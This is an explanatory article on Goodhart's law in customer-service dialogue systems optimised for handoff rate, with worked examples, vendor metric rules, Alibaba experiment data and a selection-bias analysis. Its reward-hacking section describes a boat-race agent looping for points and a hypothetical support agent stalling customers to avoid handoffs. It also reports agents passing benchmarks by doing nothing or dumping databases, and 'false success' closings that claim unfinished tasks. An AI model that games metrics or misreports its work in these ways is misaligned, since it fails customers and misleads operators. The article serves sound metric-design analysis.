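# Goodhart's law in dialogue systems optimised for handoff rate: regressional, causal and adversarial failures

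## Handoff rate as a stand-in for helping customers, and how a stand-in fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people rely on it to control an outcome. It comes from monetary economics, and automated customer service now provides everyday examples. Many companies put a dialogue system, software that converses with users to get something done, in front of their human staff and try to lower its handoff rate, the share of conversations it transfers to a person. They use this rate as a stand-in for how well the system helps customers because transfers are easier to count than solved problems. But the rate can fall while service stays the same or gets worse. This can happen in several ways, which call for different fixes.

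### What a support agent does, and what a handoff is

An automated support agent identifies the request in a customer's message, looks up the order or the relevant help article, and then replies or acts, for example by issuing a refund. It repeats this for each message until the customer leaves or a person takes over. This takeover is the handoff, also called escalation or transfer. A conversation is contained if it begins and ends with the agent, whether or not the customer's problem is solved.

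*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how handoffs worked on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, in August 2024. A language model handled the chats that Alibaba classed as standard enough for it, then less than a tenth of the total, and a human supervised each one. Monitoring software escalated a chat when the issue was beyond the system's ability or the customer was showing frustration, and supervisors could also step in on their own judgment. A handoff rate counts technical and emotional escalations equally, even though human takeover preserved service quality after the technical ones and did much less after the emotional ones. In the emotional cases, the worker typically arrived late and then sent fewer messages and offered less.

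The decision to transfer a customer usually involves rules that somebody wrote. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in which signals from the conversation can only prompt consideration of a handoff. Fixed rules then determine whether it happens, based on a running record of clarifications and the customer's requests for a person, so a single message containing the word "human" does not necessarily cause a handoff. The handoff rate therefore depends partly on how the operator (the company that runs the agent) sets the rules. If the operator starts requiring three requests for a person instead of two, the rate will probably drop the same day, even though the agent is no more capable.

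Setting such a threshold involves a trade-off. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, point out that an early handoff may spare the customer some irritation but uses up scarce staff time, while a late one saves staff time but may irritate the customer more. Their scoring rule for handoff predictions contains a coefficient, λ, which someone has to set between −1 and 1. A positive λ gives the customer's experience more weight than staff time, so the rule penalises an early transfer less than a late one.

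For some agents, a good handoff is most of the job. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that its triage agent's precision (the share of its handoffs that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted handoffs that it made) were both above 90%. A handoff rate measures neither of these. Operators will also have less freedom in California, where businesses must, from 1 January 2027, try to get a customer through to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

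### Why firms steer by the handoff rate

Employees' time is expensive, and a contained conversation is one that no employee had to answer. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* describes the containment rate, the share of conversations not handed off, as a standard part of business cases and board reports for voice agents. Many contained customers got their answer and others gave up, but a log of transfers looks the same in both cases. The article overstates the problem when it argues that containment measures only whether customers "gave up trying to reach a human".

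Software can also record a transfer as it happens, without anyone having to ask the customer. AWS's *AI agent metrics*, part of the documentation for Amazon's contact-centre product, defines "AI Handoff Rate" as the percentage of contacts with AI agents that went on to human agents or additional support. Operators still need rules about what to count.

Nothing comparable marks the moment a customer's problem is solved. Customers can rate the service, but in the Alibaba data only 17% of chats received a rating, and the customers who didn't leave one may well differ from those who did. An operator can instead track the re-contact rate, the share of customers who return about the same problem within a fixed period. Wang and colleagues used seven days and found that 43% of chats led to another contact, but human workers handled most of those chats, so the figure doesn't measure how well the software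 performed. The re-contact rate covers every customer, but it takes a week to measure and counts customers who give up as successes.

These measures can also disagree. The Alibaba experiment randomly assigned 647 workers to work with or without the agent and yielded 680,676 chats. In the chats eligible for the agent, ratings fell substantially. Chats got shorter on average, and the re-contact rate hardly changed. A manager using a single measure would have called the deployment a success based on chat length but wanted it stopped based on ratings.

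AWS offers a "Goal Success Rate" that comes closer than handoff rate to measuring whether customers were helped. A language model classifies the whole conversation as successful or not, based partly on whether the agent met the customer's main objective. The classification relies on the transcript, so a conversation can count as successful even if the agent promised a refund that never arrived.

The operator's goal is to solve customers' problems, but it optimises a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. Here the proxy is the handoff rate. This is a reasonable choice, because an agent that gets better at solving problems has less need to transfer them. Over an ordinary run of improvements, the handoff rate may well fall as the agent solves more problems. But many other things lower the handoff rate too.

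### A running example

Invented figures can illustrate the gap between handoff rate and helping customers. An operator receives 10,000 conversations a month, of which 6,000 are easy (such as tracking a parcel) and 4,000 are hard (such as disputing a charge). The agent solves 95% of the easy cases it keeps and 30% of the hard ones. Human staff solve 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. The agent keeps 5,500 easy and 500 hard conversations and transfers the rest.

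| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent keeps | 5,500 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Agent solves | 5,225 | 150 | 5,375 |
| Agent transfers | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Staff solve | 475 | 2,450 | 2,925 |
| Solved in all | 5,700 | 2,600 | 8,300 |

The handoff rate is 4,000 out of 10,000, or 40%. The goal in this example is the solved rate, which is the share of all conversations in which the customer's problem is solved. The solved rate is 83%.

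The agent and the staff do equally well on easy cases, so who answers them doesn't affect the solved rate. On hard cases, each conversation that stays with the agent reduces the number of solved problems by 0.4 on average (70% less 30%). The same handoff rate can therefore occur with different solved rates. If the agent kept every easy conversation and transferred every hard one, the handoff rate would still be 40%, but the solved rate would be 85%, the highest this company can reach with the current abilities of its agent and staff. If the agent kept everything, the handoff rate would fall to zero, its best possible value, but the solved rate would fall to 69%.

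### Goodhart's sentence and four mechanisms behind it

Central banks ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s. They wanted to control inflation and used the quantity of money as an intermediate target. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen.

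In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the paper, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, as the first reference to the law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, describes the statement as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examinations in 1997.

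Neither sentence explains why the relationship collapses, which an operator needs to know to fix the problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets out four mechanisms, expanding a list Garrabrant posted in December 2017. It uses the term "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the three failures. Selecting on a proxy also selects for its error, so the goal improves less than the proxy suggests. In the simplest model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. An option with a very high M probably has both a high G and favourable noise, so we should expect its G to be lower than its M. This happens with any inexact measure. An operator that tries ten versions of its agent for a week each and keeps the one with the lowest handoff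 rate has partly picked the version that had an easy week by chance.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal, and this breaks the link between them. For example, if the operator removes the "talk to a person" button, handoffs drop but the agent solves no more problems than before.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong optimisation reaches situations in which the relation between the stand-in and the goal seen in ordinary data no longer holds. That relation may have been a simplification that fitted only the observed range, or the world may work differently past some point. For example, an operator might have records for handoff rates between 35% and 50%, where lower rates went with better help for customers. If the operator pushes the agent towards 5%, the agent keeps fraud claims and bereavement cases that it has never handled alone, and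 the records contain no information about how those conversations go.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second party with different aims responds to the proxy and breaks its link with the goal. For example, a software vendor that earns a fee for each contained conversation has a reason to close chats after a minute's silence. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like this, where the incentive creates the adversary, "cobra effects", after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

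The four kinds of failure often occur together. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that the scheme is not fully formalised, but it is precise enough to distinguish a week when the handoff rate was low by chance from one when it was low because customers had no button to ask for a human.

### Selection and intervention

Selection picks among existing options by their proxy value, while intervention changes the system so that the proxy value changes. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, but causal Goodhart, in Manheim and Garrabrant's account, requires an intervention. The difference is easy to miss because the same data can be a good guide to one but not the other.

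At the invented company, the agent solved 5,375 of the 6,000 contained conversations, or about 90%, and staff solved 2,925 of the 4,000 transferred ones, or about 73%. These percentages are sound for selection, since a conversation picked at random from the contained group is more likely to have been solved. They don't show that containment is good for customers, or what would happen if the operator forced more conversations to be contained. The contained conversations did well because nearly all of them were easy. Difficulty is a shared cause here, since it makes both a transfer and a failure more likely.

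Suppose the operator now changes the transfer rule so that the agent keeps another 500 hard conversations. The handoff rate falls from 40% to 35%. The agent solves 150 of those cases, whereas staff would have solved 350, so the solved rate falls from 83% to 81%. If the new rule had instead kept 500 easy conversations that the agent was needlessly transferring, the handoff rate would also have fallen to 35%, but the solved rate would have stayed at 83%. The two changes would look the same on a dashboard that shows only handoffs.

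A handoff is one of the ways a customer's problem gets solved, so tampering with handoffs can reduce the help customers get as well as spoil the handoff rate as a measure of it. The textbook cases lack this direct harm to the goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher alters grades, which ruins them as a measure but doesn't change what the pupils know.

An operator who only selects among existing options is still at risk, because those options may contain somebody's earlier intervention. If one of ten candidate versions hides the button, choosing by handoff rate will tend to pick that version. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this, saying that under selection a mistake about causes turns up as an extremal effect or a worse regressional one. Training a dialogue system on a reward raises the same worry on a much larger scale, because training searches through a vast number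 of possible policies (the rules, learned or written, by which the system chooses its next reply or action) and favours those that score well, however they do it.

### Four expressions that sound alike

Writers use several overlapping terms for problems with proxies. For a support system, asking who acts, on what, and when helps to distinguish them.

| Expression | Who acts | On what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
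| Adversarial Goodhart | Any party whose aims differ from the operator's | The proxy, or whatever determines it | At any stage |
| Adversarial reward shaping | A party with other aims, such as a vendor or a hostile user | The reward signal from which the system learns | During training |
| Gaming a deployed metric | People whom the metric judges or pays, such as a vendor or a team manager | The behaviour or records that the metric counts | Once the metric is in use |
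| Reward hacking | The dialogue system, through the policy it learns | A flaw in the reward or a gap in the training environment | During training, with the behaviour carrying over into use |

Adversarial reward shaping is one case of adversarial Goodhart. In ordinary reward shaping, developers add terms to a training reward to guide learning. It becomes adversarial when someone with other aims influences the signal. Security researchers study this hostile version as reward poisoning. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the hostile and helpful versions within one mathematical framework, and distinguishes both from test-time attacks, in which the policy is already fixed and the attacker manipulates only what the system perceives. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists conversational assistants among the applications that take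 their reward directly from user feedback, which lets users corrupt it.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models how people game a metric after it is deployed. A statistician fits a prediction formula to honest historical data and then publishes it, and the people it will score can shift their inputs at a cost. In the simplest version, where the cost grows with the square of the shift, each person moves an input by β/c, where β is the formula's weight on that input and c measures how costly it is to fake. Faking therefore increases with the weight and decreases with the cost. A handoff count that decides a vendor's fee, and that the vendor can alter by relabelling a record, has a large weight and a low cost of faking. The paper explicitly contrasts this setting with one in which people misreport in the training data itself.

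Reward hacking requires no outside party. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective, and treats it as a form of Goodhart's law. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, in which researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the in-game score. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never needed to finish the course, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

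A support agent penalised for each handoff could do something similar by repeatedly asking for the order number until the customer leaves. It would be pursuing the reward the operator wrote, not working against the operator. The distinction between this and adversarial Goodhart may not hold, since the survey also cites evidence that learned shortcuts can generalise into deception and strategic gaming of oversight.

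One act can also belong to two rows of the table. For example, a vendor might start recording transfers as "scheduled callbacks". If the records are used only for a monthly dashboard, the vendor is gaming a deployed metric, and the operator can undo the damage by recounting the transfers. If the operator also uses those records to compute the reward for the next training run, the vendor is shaping the reward too, intentionally or not. The agent then learns to schedule callbacks, and recounting past transfers won't change what it has learned.

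## Deciding what counts as a handoff and what counts as success

A vendor can pass off transfers as "scheduled callbacks" only if nobody has written down what counts as a transfer. An operator needs to settle several such counting rules before its handoff rate means much, because each can move the rate by several points without any change to the agent.

### Which conversations to count

The handoff rate is a share of conversations, so the operator first has to decide what counts as a conversation. Suppose 1,000 more people open the chat window in the running example, type "hello" and leave. If the operator counts these visits as conversations, the handoff rate drops from 40% to 36%.

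Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, does not count a reply to a greeting as an answer. Its competitor Zendesk puts conversations that contained only small talk or system replies in a separate class, but still includes them in the denominator of its automation rate (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). This is the cautious choice for an automation rate because it lowers the rate, but it also lowers a handoff rate, which makes the agent look better.

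Customers who leave partway through without saying why are harder to classify. Intercom sorts them by the agent's last message. If Fin gave an answer, the customer's silence counts as a resolution. If Fin asked a clarifying question, the conversation counts as abandoned. The rule is easy to apply, but the result depends on the agent's habits as well as on the customer. An agent that guesses at an answer will be credited with more resolutions than one that stops to ask which order the customer means. The distinction doesn't affect the handoff rate, since none of these customers reached a person.

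### Transfers that policy requires and transfers that customers request

Some transfers are the right outcome. For example, a company may want a person to handle every report of a stolen card. If 1,000 of the 4,000 transfers in the running example are like this, the operator could report a handoff rate of 40% counting all transfers, 30% with these removed from the numerator, or 33% with them removed from the denominator as well.

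Intercom counts a "Procedure handoff", which follows instructions the operator wrote for a particular task, as a successful outcome. It does not count an escalation as a success, for instance when the customer asks for a person or shows frustration. One argument for separating them is that an operator under pressure to lower a single combined number may stop requiring a person to handle stolen cards. But exempting one category lets people misclassify ordinary transfers to keep them out of the count. Reporting the total and listing the required transfers separately avoids most of both problems.

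The handoff rate leaves out customers who ask for a person and never get one. Intercom's help page says that a conversation is not a billable outcome if the customer explicitly asks for a human at any point, but it also describes what looks like an exception. Operators can have Fin collect some information before the transfer, and if a customer who has asked for a person goes quiet at that stage, the conversation still counts as resolved. To track these customers, an operator needs a separate count of requests for a person, whatever happened next.

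### Returns and the waiting period

Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Under that wording, the resolution still counts if the customer phones or opens a new chat instead. To catch these returns, the operator has to match customers across channels, by account or order number, and judge whether the new contact is about the same problem.

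A company also has to choose how long to wait before counting a case as solved. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way can't know for some days whether it is. Alibaba waits seven days. Zendesk used 72 hours of inactivity in the rules it published before its 2026 changes. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a post on Intercom's user forum, puts that company's wait at 24 hours. A longer wait catches more failures but delays the results.

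Under Zendesk's earlier rules, some automatic email replies counted as resolutions if neither the customer nor the staff replied publicly within 72 hours, so a support team could raise its automation rate by responding slowly. One customer complained of roughly this problem in the comments under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*. By its own count, about 30 of the 100 tickets it checked had not been resolved automatically, and it said its response time could exceed 72 hours in peak season.

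### Six conversations under five rules

Companies use "deflection" loosely. A common meaning is that no staff member had to handle the request in any channel, so a contained chat followed by a phone call is not a deflection. The table applies this meaning, and a resolution rule like Intercom's, to six invented conversations.

| Conversation | Handed off | Contained | Deflected | Resolved, if silence counts | Solved |
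|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tracks a parcel; customer says thanks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent links the wrong article; customer gives up | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent misstates a refund; customer phones the next day | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent asks for an order number; customer leaves | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Customer reports a stolen card; policy requires a person, who blocks it | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
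| Customer disputes a charge and asks for a person, who settles it | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rate | 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last three rates are equal by coincidence, as the parcel query is the only conversation they all include. If only explicit confirmation counted as a resolution, the resolution rate would be 17%.

### How vendors treat a customer's silence

Intercom's help page defines a resolution as a customer either confirming that the answer was satisfactory or leaving without asking for more help, which it calls an "assumed resolution". If a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves, that still counts as a resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. A conversation can also remain resolved after a member of staff joins it, provided that Fin had already answered and the customer had not asked for anything further.

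In 2026 Intercom gave Fin's average resolution rate as 67% across more than 7,000 customer teams. By the help page's definition, that includes people who just left. In the forum post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a user reported that Fin took part in 40 conversations and 16 were marked as resolved, but Fin had not solved 9 of those. Excluding them would cut the rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post says 12.5%). Forty conversations from one dissatisfied user are weak evidence about the average, but they show how large the gap between marked and actual resolutions can get.

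Satisfied customers often leave without a word, so there is a case for counting silence as success. In the running example, the agent solves 5,375 of the 10,000 conversations, or 54%. If a fifth of those customers confirm it, a rule that requires confirmation gives a resolution rate of 11%. If every contained customer leaves quietly after an answer, a rule that counts silence gives 60%, which is much closer to the true rate. But if the agent keeps every conversation, the same rule gives 100%, while the agent solves only 69%. The error grows from 6 points to 31 because the agent now keeps the hard cases, as it would under a strong push to contain conversations.

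As well as relying on the customer's silence, Zendesk has a language model read the conversation to verify that the request "was actually satisfactorily resolved" without a human. Since May 2026 the company has distinguished a "verified" resolution, which passed this check, from a "contained" one, which the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. Its headline automation rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes both. For example, if 1,000 conversations include 300 verified, 200 contained, 400 escalated and 100 small talk, the rate is 30% under the old formula and 50% under the new one. Zendesk told its customers to expect a rise, and it is reclassifying up to two years of past conversations to keep the dashboard consistent. This does not adjust targets that managers set under the old formula.

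Like AWS's "Goal Success Rate", this check relies on the transcript, and an agent can sound finished when it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, each with an automatic test of whether the agent had made the right changes to the company's records. "False success", where the agent's closing suggests it completed the task but the records show it didn't, made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, or about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. It made up only 3% of failures in telecom, so the problem varies a lot with the type of task. A reviewer with access to the records could catch these cases, and an operator's own reviewers usually have that access.

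### An agent that does nothing

A low handoff rate means only that handoffs were rare. Anything that prevents a handoff lowers the rate, including ending the conversation. An agent that hung up on every customer would have a handoff rate of 0% and a containment rate of 100% without solving any of their problems.

Researchers have found a similar gap in a well-known test of support agents. τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra released in June 2024, gives an agent a policy document, a set of tools and a simulated customer. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and in some tasks also checks the agent's replies for required information. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse them, so the correct final database is identical to the original.

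Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, because the correct outcome in those tasks was an unchanged database. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had passed 35% of the airline tasks. The empty-response agent had not read the ticket rules or told customers why their changes were impossible. They also found that an agent could pass another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by pasting the whole database into its reply, because the grading program only checked that the right text appeared somewhere.

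Sierra has since revised the tasks. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, from March 2026, describes corrections to wrong expected actions, ambiguous tasks and loose criteria. Many of these corrections came from outside audits. The announcement does not mention the do-nothing result. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems in grading or specification.

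The scoring changed less than the tasks did. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the releases and notes that airline tasks keep the database and required-output checks. Of the 114 retail tasks, 112 are now set up to combine the database check with a language model's judgement of statements about the conversation, but only 40 of them contain any such statements. An agent that takes no action can therefore probably still pass some tasks, at least if it replies politely.

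Literally empty replies cause a different problem. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports that the scoring software treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried it up to three times and then left the trial out of the score. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline trials in empty replies and scored 93.3%. Its score fell to 28.7% when the researchers counted such trials as failures. They also found that about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were still unsolvable or had an answer that depended on luck.

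Both faults have direct counterparts in a support operation. An operator that leaves crashed sessions out of its statistics, even though those customers got no help, is doing what the benchmark did with empty replies. It takes almost no effort to calculate the score that a proposed set of rules would give an agent that never replies.

### The Alibaba experiment

Evidence from real customers comes from the Alibaba experiment, in which Wang and colleagues could also see which chats a human had taken over.

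Alibaba randomised the 647 workers by employee ID. For the first two weeks of August 2024, all of them handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 supervised the agent on the chats that Alibaba classed as "AI-eligible" and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 continued without it. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two periods, allowing for fixed differences between workers and between days. Alibaba did not change how it routed chats to workers, so the two groups should have received similar cases. Of the 680,676 chats, 39,432 were AI-eligible.

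In AI-eligible chats, duration fell by 16.8% and ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned about the same problem rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A second analysis, which grouped the data by hour instead of by day, found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. "No detectable change" is a fair summary of the main result, but the data don't rule out a modest increase in unsolved problems.

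A handoff rate also leaves out the agent's benefit to customers who never dealt with it. In the chats that workers handled alone, ratings rose by 0.091 points and duration fell by 1.8%, apparently because the workers switched away from those chats less often.

Wang and colleagues then divided the agent's chats by how they ended. A person took over 65% of them, so this agent had a high handoff rate even on work that Alibaba considered suitable for it. The table compares each group with similar chats that humans handled from start to finish.

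| How the agent's chat ended | Chats | Duration | Re-contact within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | No detectable change | −0.858 |
| Software escalated a technical problem | 4,879 | +21% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

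The duration figures differ from the paper's because the paper reports changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages. The difference is slight for small changes (the 16.8% above should be about 15.5%), but the paper's 64.6% reduction for chats without escalation should be about 48%.

These comparisons are weaker than the main result because they rest on matching rather than random assignment. Alibaba could randomise workers, but nobody can tell which of a control worker's chats would have ended in an escalation if the agent had handled them. The researchers therefore paired each of the agent's chats with a control worker's chat that was similar in the type of issue, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance. The matching used only information from before the chat went wrong, so it could not distinguish a customer who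 opens politely and loses patience five minutes later from one who stays calm. Some of the customers in the frustrated group might therefore have been unhappy whoever handled their chat.

For chats without an escalation, the bias probably runs the other way, because that group excludes conversations that went visibly wrong, while the human chats matched to it do not. The group's ratings were still 0.858 points lower. Weighting each group's change in ratings by its number of chats gives an average fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison. About two thirds of that fall comes from chats that nobody escalated, all of which count as successes under a handoff rate.

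Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings in this group to the agent's communication style, since customers were no more likely to come back than after a human chat. They may well be right, but customers who have given up don't come back either, so we can't tell from the re-contact rate.

### What ratings and re-contact rates miss

Only 17% of chats overall received a rating, and the share was similar for workers with and without the agent. That is reassuring about the experiment as a whole, but fewer than 6% of chats were AI-eligible, so a shift in who rated those chats would barely show in the total. Some of the comparisons by type of escalation also rest on few ratings. The comparison for frustrated customers used 446, including ratings from the matched human chats.

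Ratings also depend on more than whether the problem was solved. A customer may give one star because the company rightly refused them a refund, or five stars because they believed a false promise that they would get a refund. Customers give the rating at the end of the chat, before they can find out that the promised refund won't arrive.

The re-contact rate allows time for that. But it misses customers who give up, and it counts as failures those whose problems take several contacts, such as a customer told to write again if the parcel hasn't come by Friday. Alibaba's 43% re-contact rate therefore doesn't mean that the staff failed 43% of their customers. The rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a service that handle the same mix of cases than for estimating how many problems remain unsolved.

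Neither the re-contact rate nor the average customer rating can replace the goal of solving customers' problems, but each misses different customers. A customer who gives up in annoyance improves the re-contact rate but, if he leaves a rating, lowers the average. An operator that tracks both measures is harder to mislead than one that tracks only one, but it still needs some direct check on whether problems were solved.

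### A specification for the running example

The company in the running example could write its rules down as follows.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Conversations | Every conversation in which a customer states a request, including those that crash or that the customer abandons. A greeting alone does not count. |
| Goal | The solved rate: the share of these conversations in which the agent or the staff solve the problem. Reviewers judge a random sample seven days after the last message, using order and payment records, and contact the customer if the records don't settle it. A refusal counts as solved only if policy required it and the customer was given the reason. Current value: 83%. |
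| Proxy | The handoff rate: the share of these conversations that staff take over, including scheduled callbacks and transfers that policy requires, with the required ones also on a separate line. Current value: 40%. |
| Check: returns | The share of customers who come back about the same problem within seven days, through any channel, with separate figures for contained and transferred conversations. |
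| Check: ratings | The average rating and the share of customers who gave one, with the same separation. |
| Check: unmet requests | The number of customers who asked for a person and did not reach one. |
| Check: silence | The number of conversations that ended without an answer from the agent or a transfer. |
| Check: doing nothing | The result of applying every rule to an agent that never replies. Its solved rate must be zero. |
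| Changes | Anyone who changes a rule recalculates the past year under the new one before comparing months. |

The solved rate takes the most work to measure, because reviewers have to read conversations and look things up. If they judge 400 conversations a month, the estimate has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points in either direction, so a fall from 83% to 81% could easily go unnoticed. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would require about 1,400 conversations a month.

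## Choosing among versions: how much of the measured gain is real

Checking solved cases by hand is slow, so an operator comparing many versions of its agent will usually rank them by handoff rate and keep the lowest. That version's low rate is probably partly luck, and it will tend to rise once the version goes into service. Part of the remaining improvement may also be unrelated to solving problems. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and an operator can estimate its size in advance.

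### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the lucky-winner problem the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The winner has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best option. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and no option has a higher true value. The proof works for any distribution of errors, as long as the estimates are unbiased.

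The size of the overestimate depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. If they all have the same true value and the errors are normal, the average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce it, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

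Errors that all the versions share distort the choice between them less. If the operator runs its versions in the same weeks and assigns customers to them at random, a postal strike will raise every version's handoff rate by a similar amount and hardly affect the ranking. If each version runs in a different week, the strike will make only one of them look worse.

### The proxy as goal plus error

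Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional Goodhart as M = G + e, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and e is random error.

Suppose G and e are normal and independent, and that both average zero because we measure everything as a difference from the average version. The best guess of G for a version with measured value M is then

E[G | M] = k × M, where k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

This is the regression line of G on M, and its slope, the shrinkage factor k, is Cov(G, M) / Var(M). The error is independent of G, so the covariance is Var(G), and Var(M) is the sum of the variances of G and the error. For normal variables, the regression line gives the exact conditional average. If half of the variance in measured values is noise, k is 0.5, and we should expect half of any measured gain to be real.

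The same k applies to the winner as to every other version. If the model is right, knowing that a version beat the others adds no information about it beyond its own measurement.

Handoff rate has two sources of error as a measure of how well a version solves problems. The first is sampling noise, which arises because each version serves a limited number of customers and some versions get easier ones by chance. The second is mismatch, the part of a version's true handoff rate that is unrelated to solving problems. For example, one version may word its offer of a transfer so that fewer people notice it. More data reduces sampling noise but not mismatch.

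### Twenty versions of one agent

Suppose the company in the running example tries 20 versions of its agent, each on 2,400 randomly assigned conversations. At a handoff rate near 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 2,400), or 1 percentage point. The versions' true handoff rates are normally distributed around the current 40% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their true solved rates vary by the same amount around 83%. The correlation between a version's true drop in handoffs and its true gain in solved cases is 0.6. These figures are invented, and the 0.6 in particular is a guess that an operator would have to check.

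The measured drops have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41 points. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, according to the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The winning version should therefore show a drop of about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 points. The shrinkage factor is 1/2, so only 1.32 points of that drop are real. Since the two true rates vary equally, each point of real drop comes with an expected gain of 0.6 points in the solved rate, for a total expected gain of 0.79 points.

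The operator measures 264 fewer handoffs per 10,000 monthly conversations but will get only about 132 fewer, along with about 79 more solved problems. The table repeats the calculation for other trial sizes.

| Conversations per version | Sampling error | Winner's measured drop | Winner's real drop | Gain in solved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.0 | 4.18 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 2,400 | 1.0 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
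| 9,600 | 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.12 |

All figures except the trial sizes are in percentage points. The version chosen in the smallest trial shows the largest measured drop in handoff rate but the least improvement. With unlimited data, the measured drop is entirely real, but the solved rate still rises by only 1.12 points. Choosing by true solved rate would have raised it by 1.87 points, and the difference is due to the mismatch between handoff rate and solved rate.

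Testing twenty versions on 2,400 conversations each also takes 48,000 conversations, nearly five months of this company's traffic. If the operator spread the same traffic over 40 versions, the winner's measured drop would rise to 3.74 points, but its real drop would fall slightly to 1.25. With ten versions, the figures would be 1.88 and 1.26. Testing more versions on the same traffic therefore reliably increases the measured drop, but doesn't reliably produce a better agent.

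### When the top version is the right choice

In the simple model, the version with the largest measured drop is still the best choice, because a larger measured drop means a larger expected real drop and a larger expected gain in solved cases. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, also describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate overestimating the winner from failing to pick the best version. They compare the winner's measured value with its true value and with the true value of the best option. In the example, the winner measures 2.64 but is worth 1.32, while the best of the 20 versions is worth 1.87 on average. The operator overestimates the winner by 1.32 points and loses 0.55 points by not finding the best version. Correcting the 2.64 afterwards does not recover the 0.55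 points, because the same version still wins.

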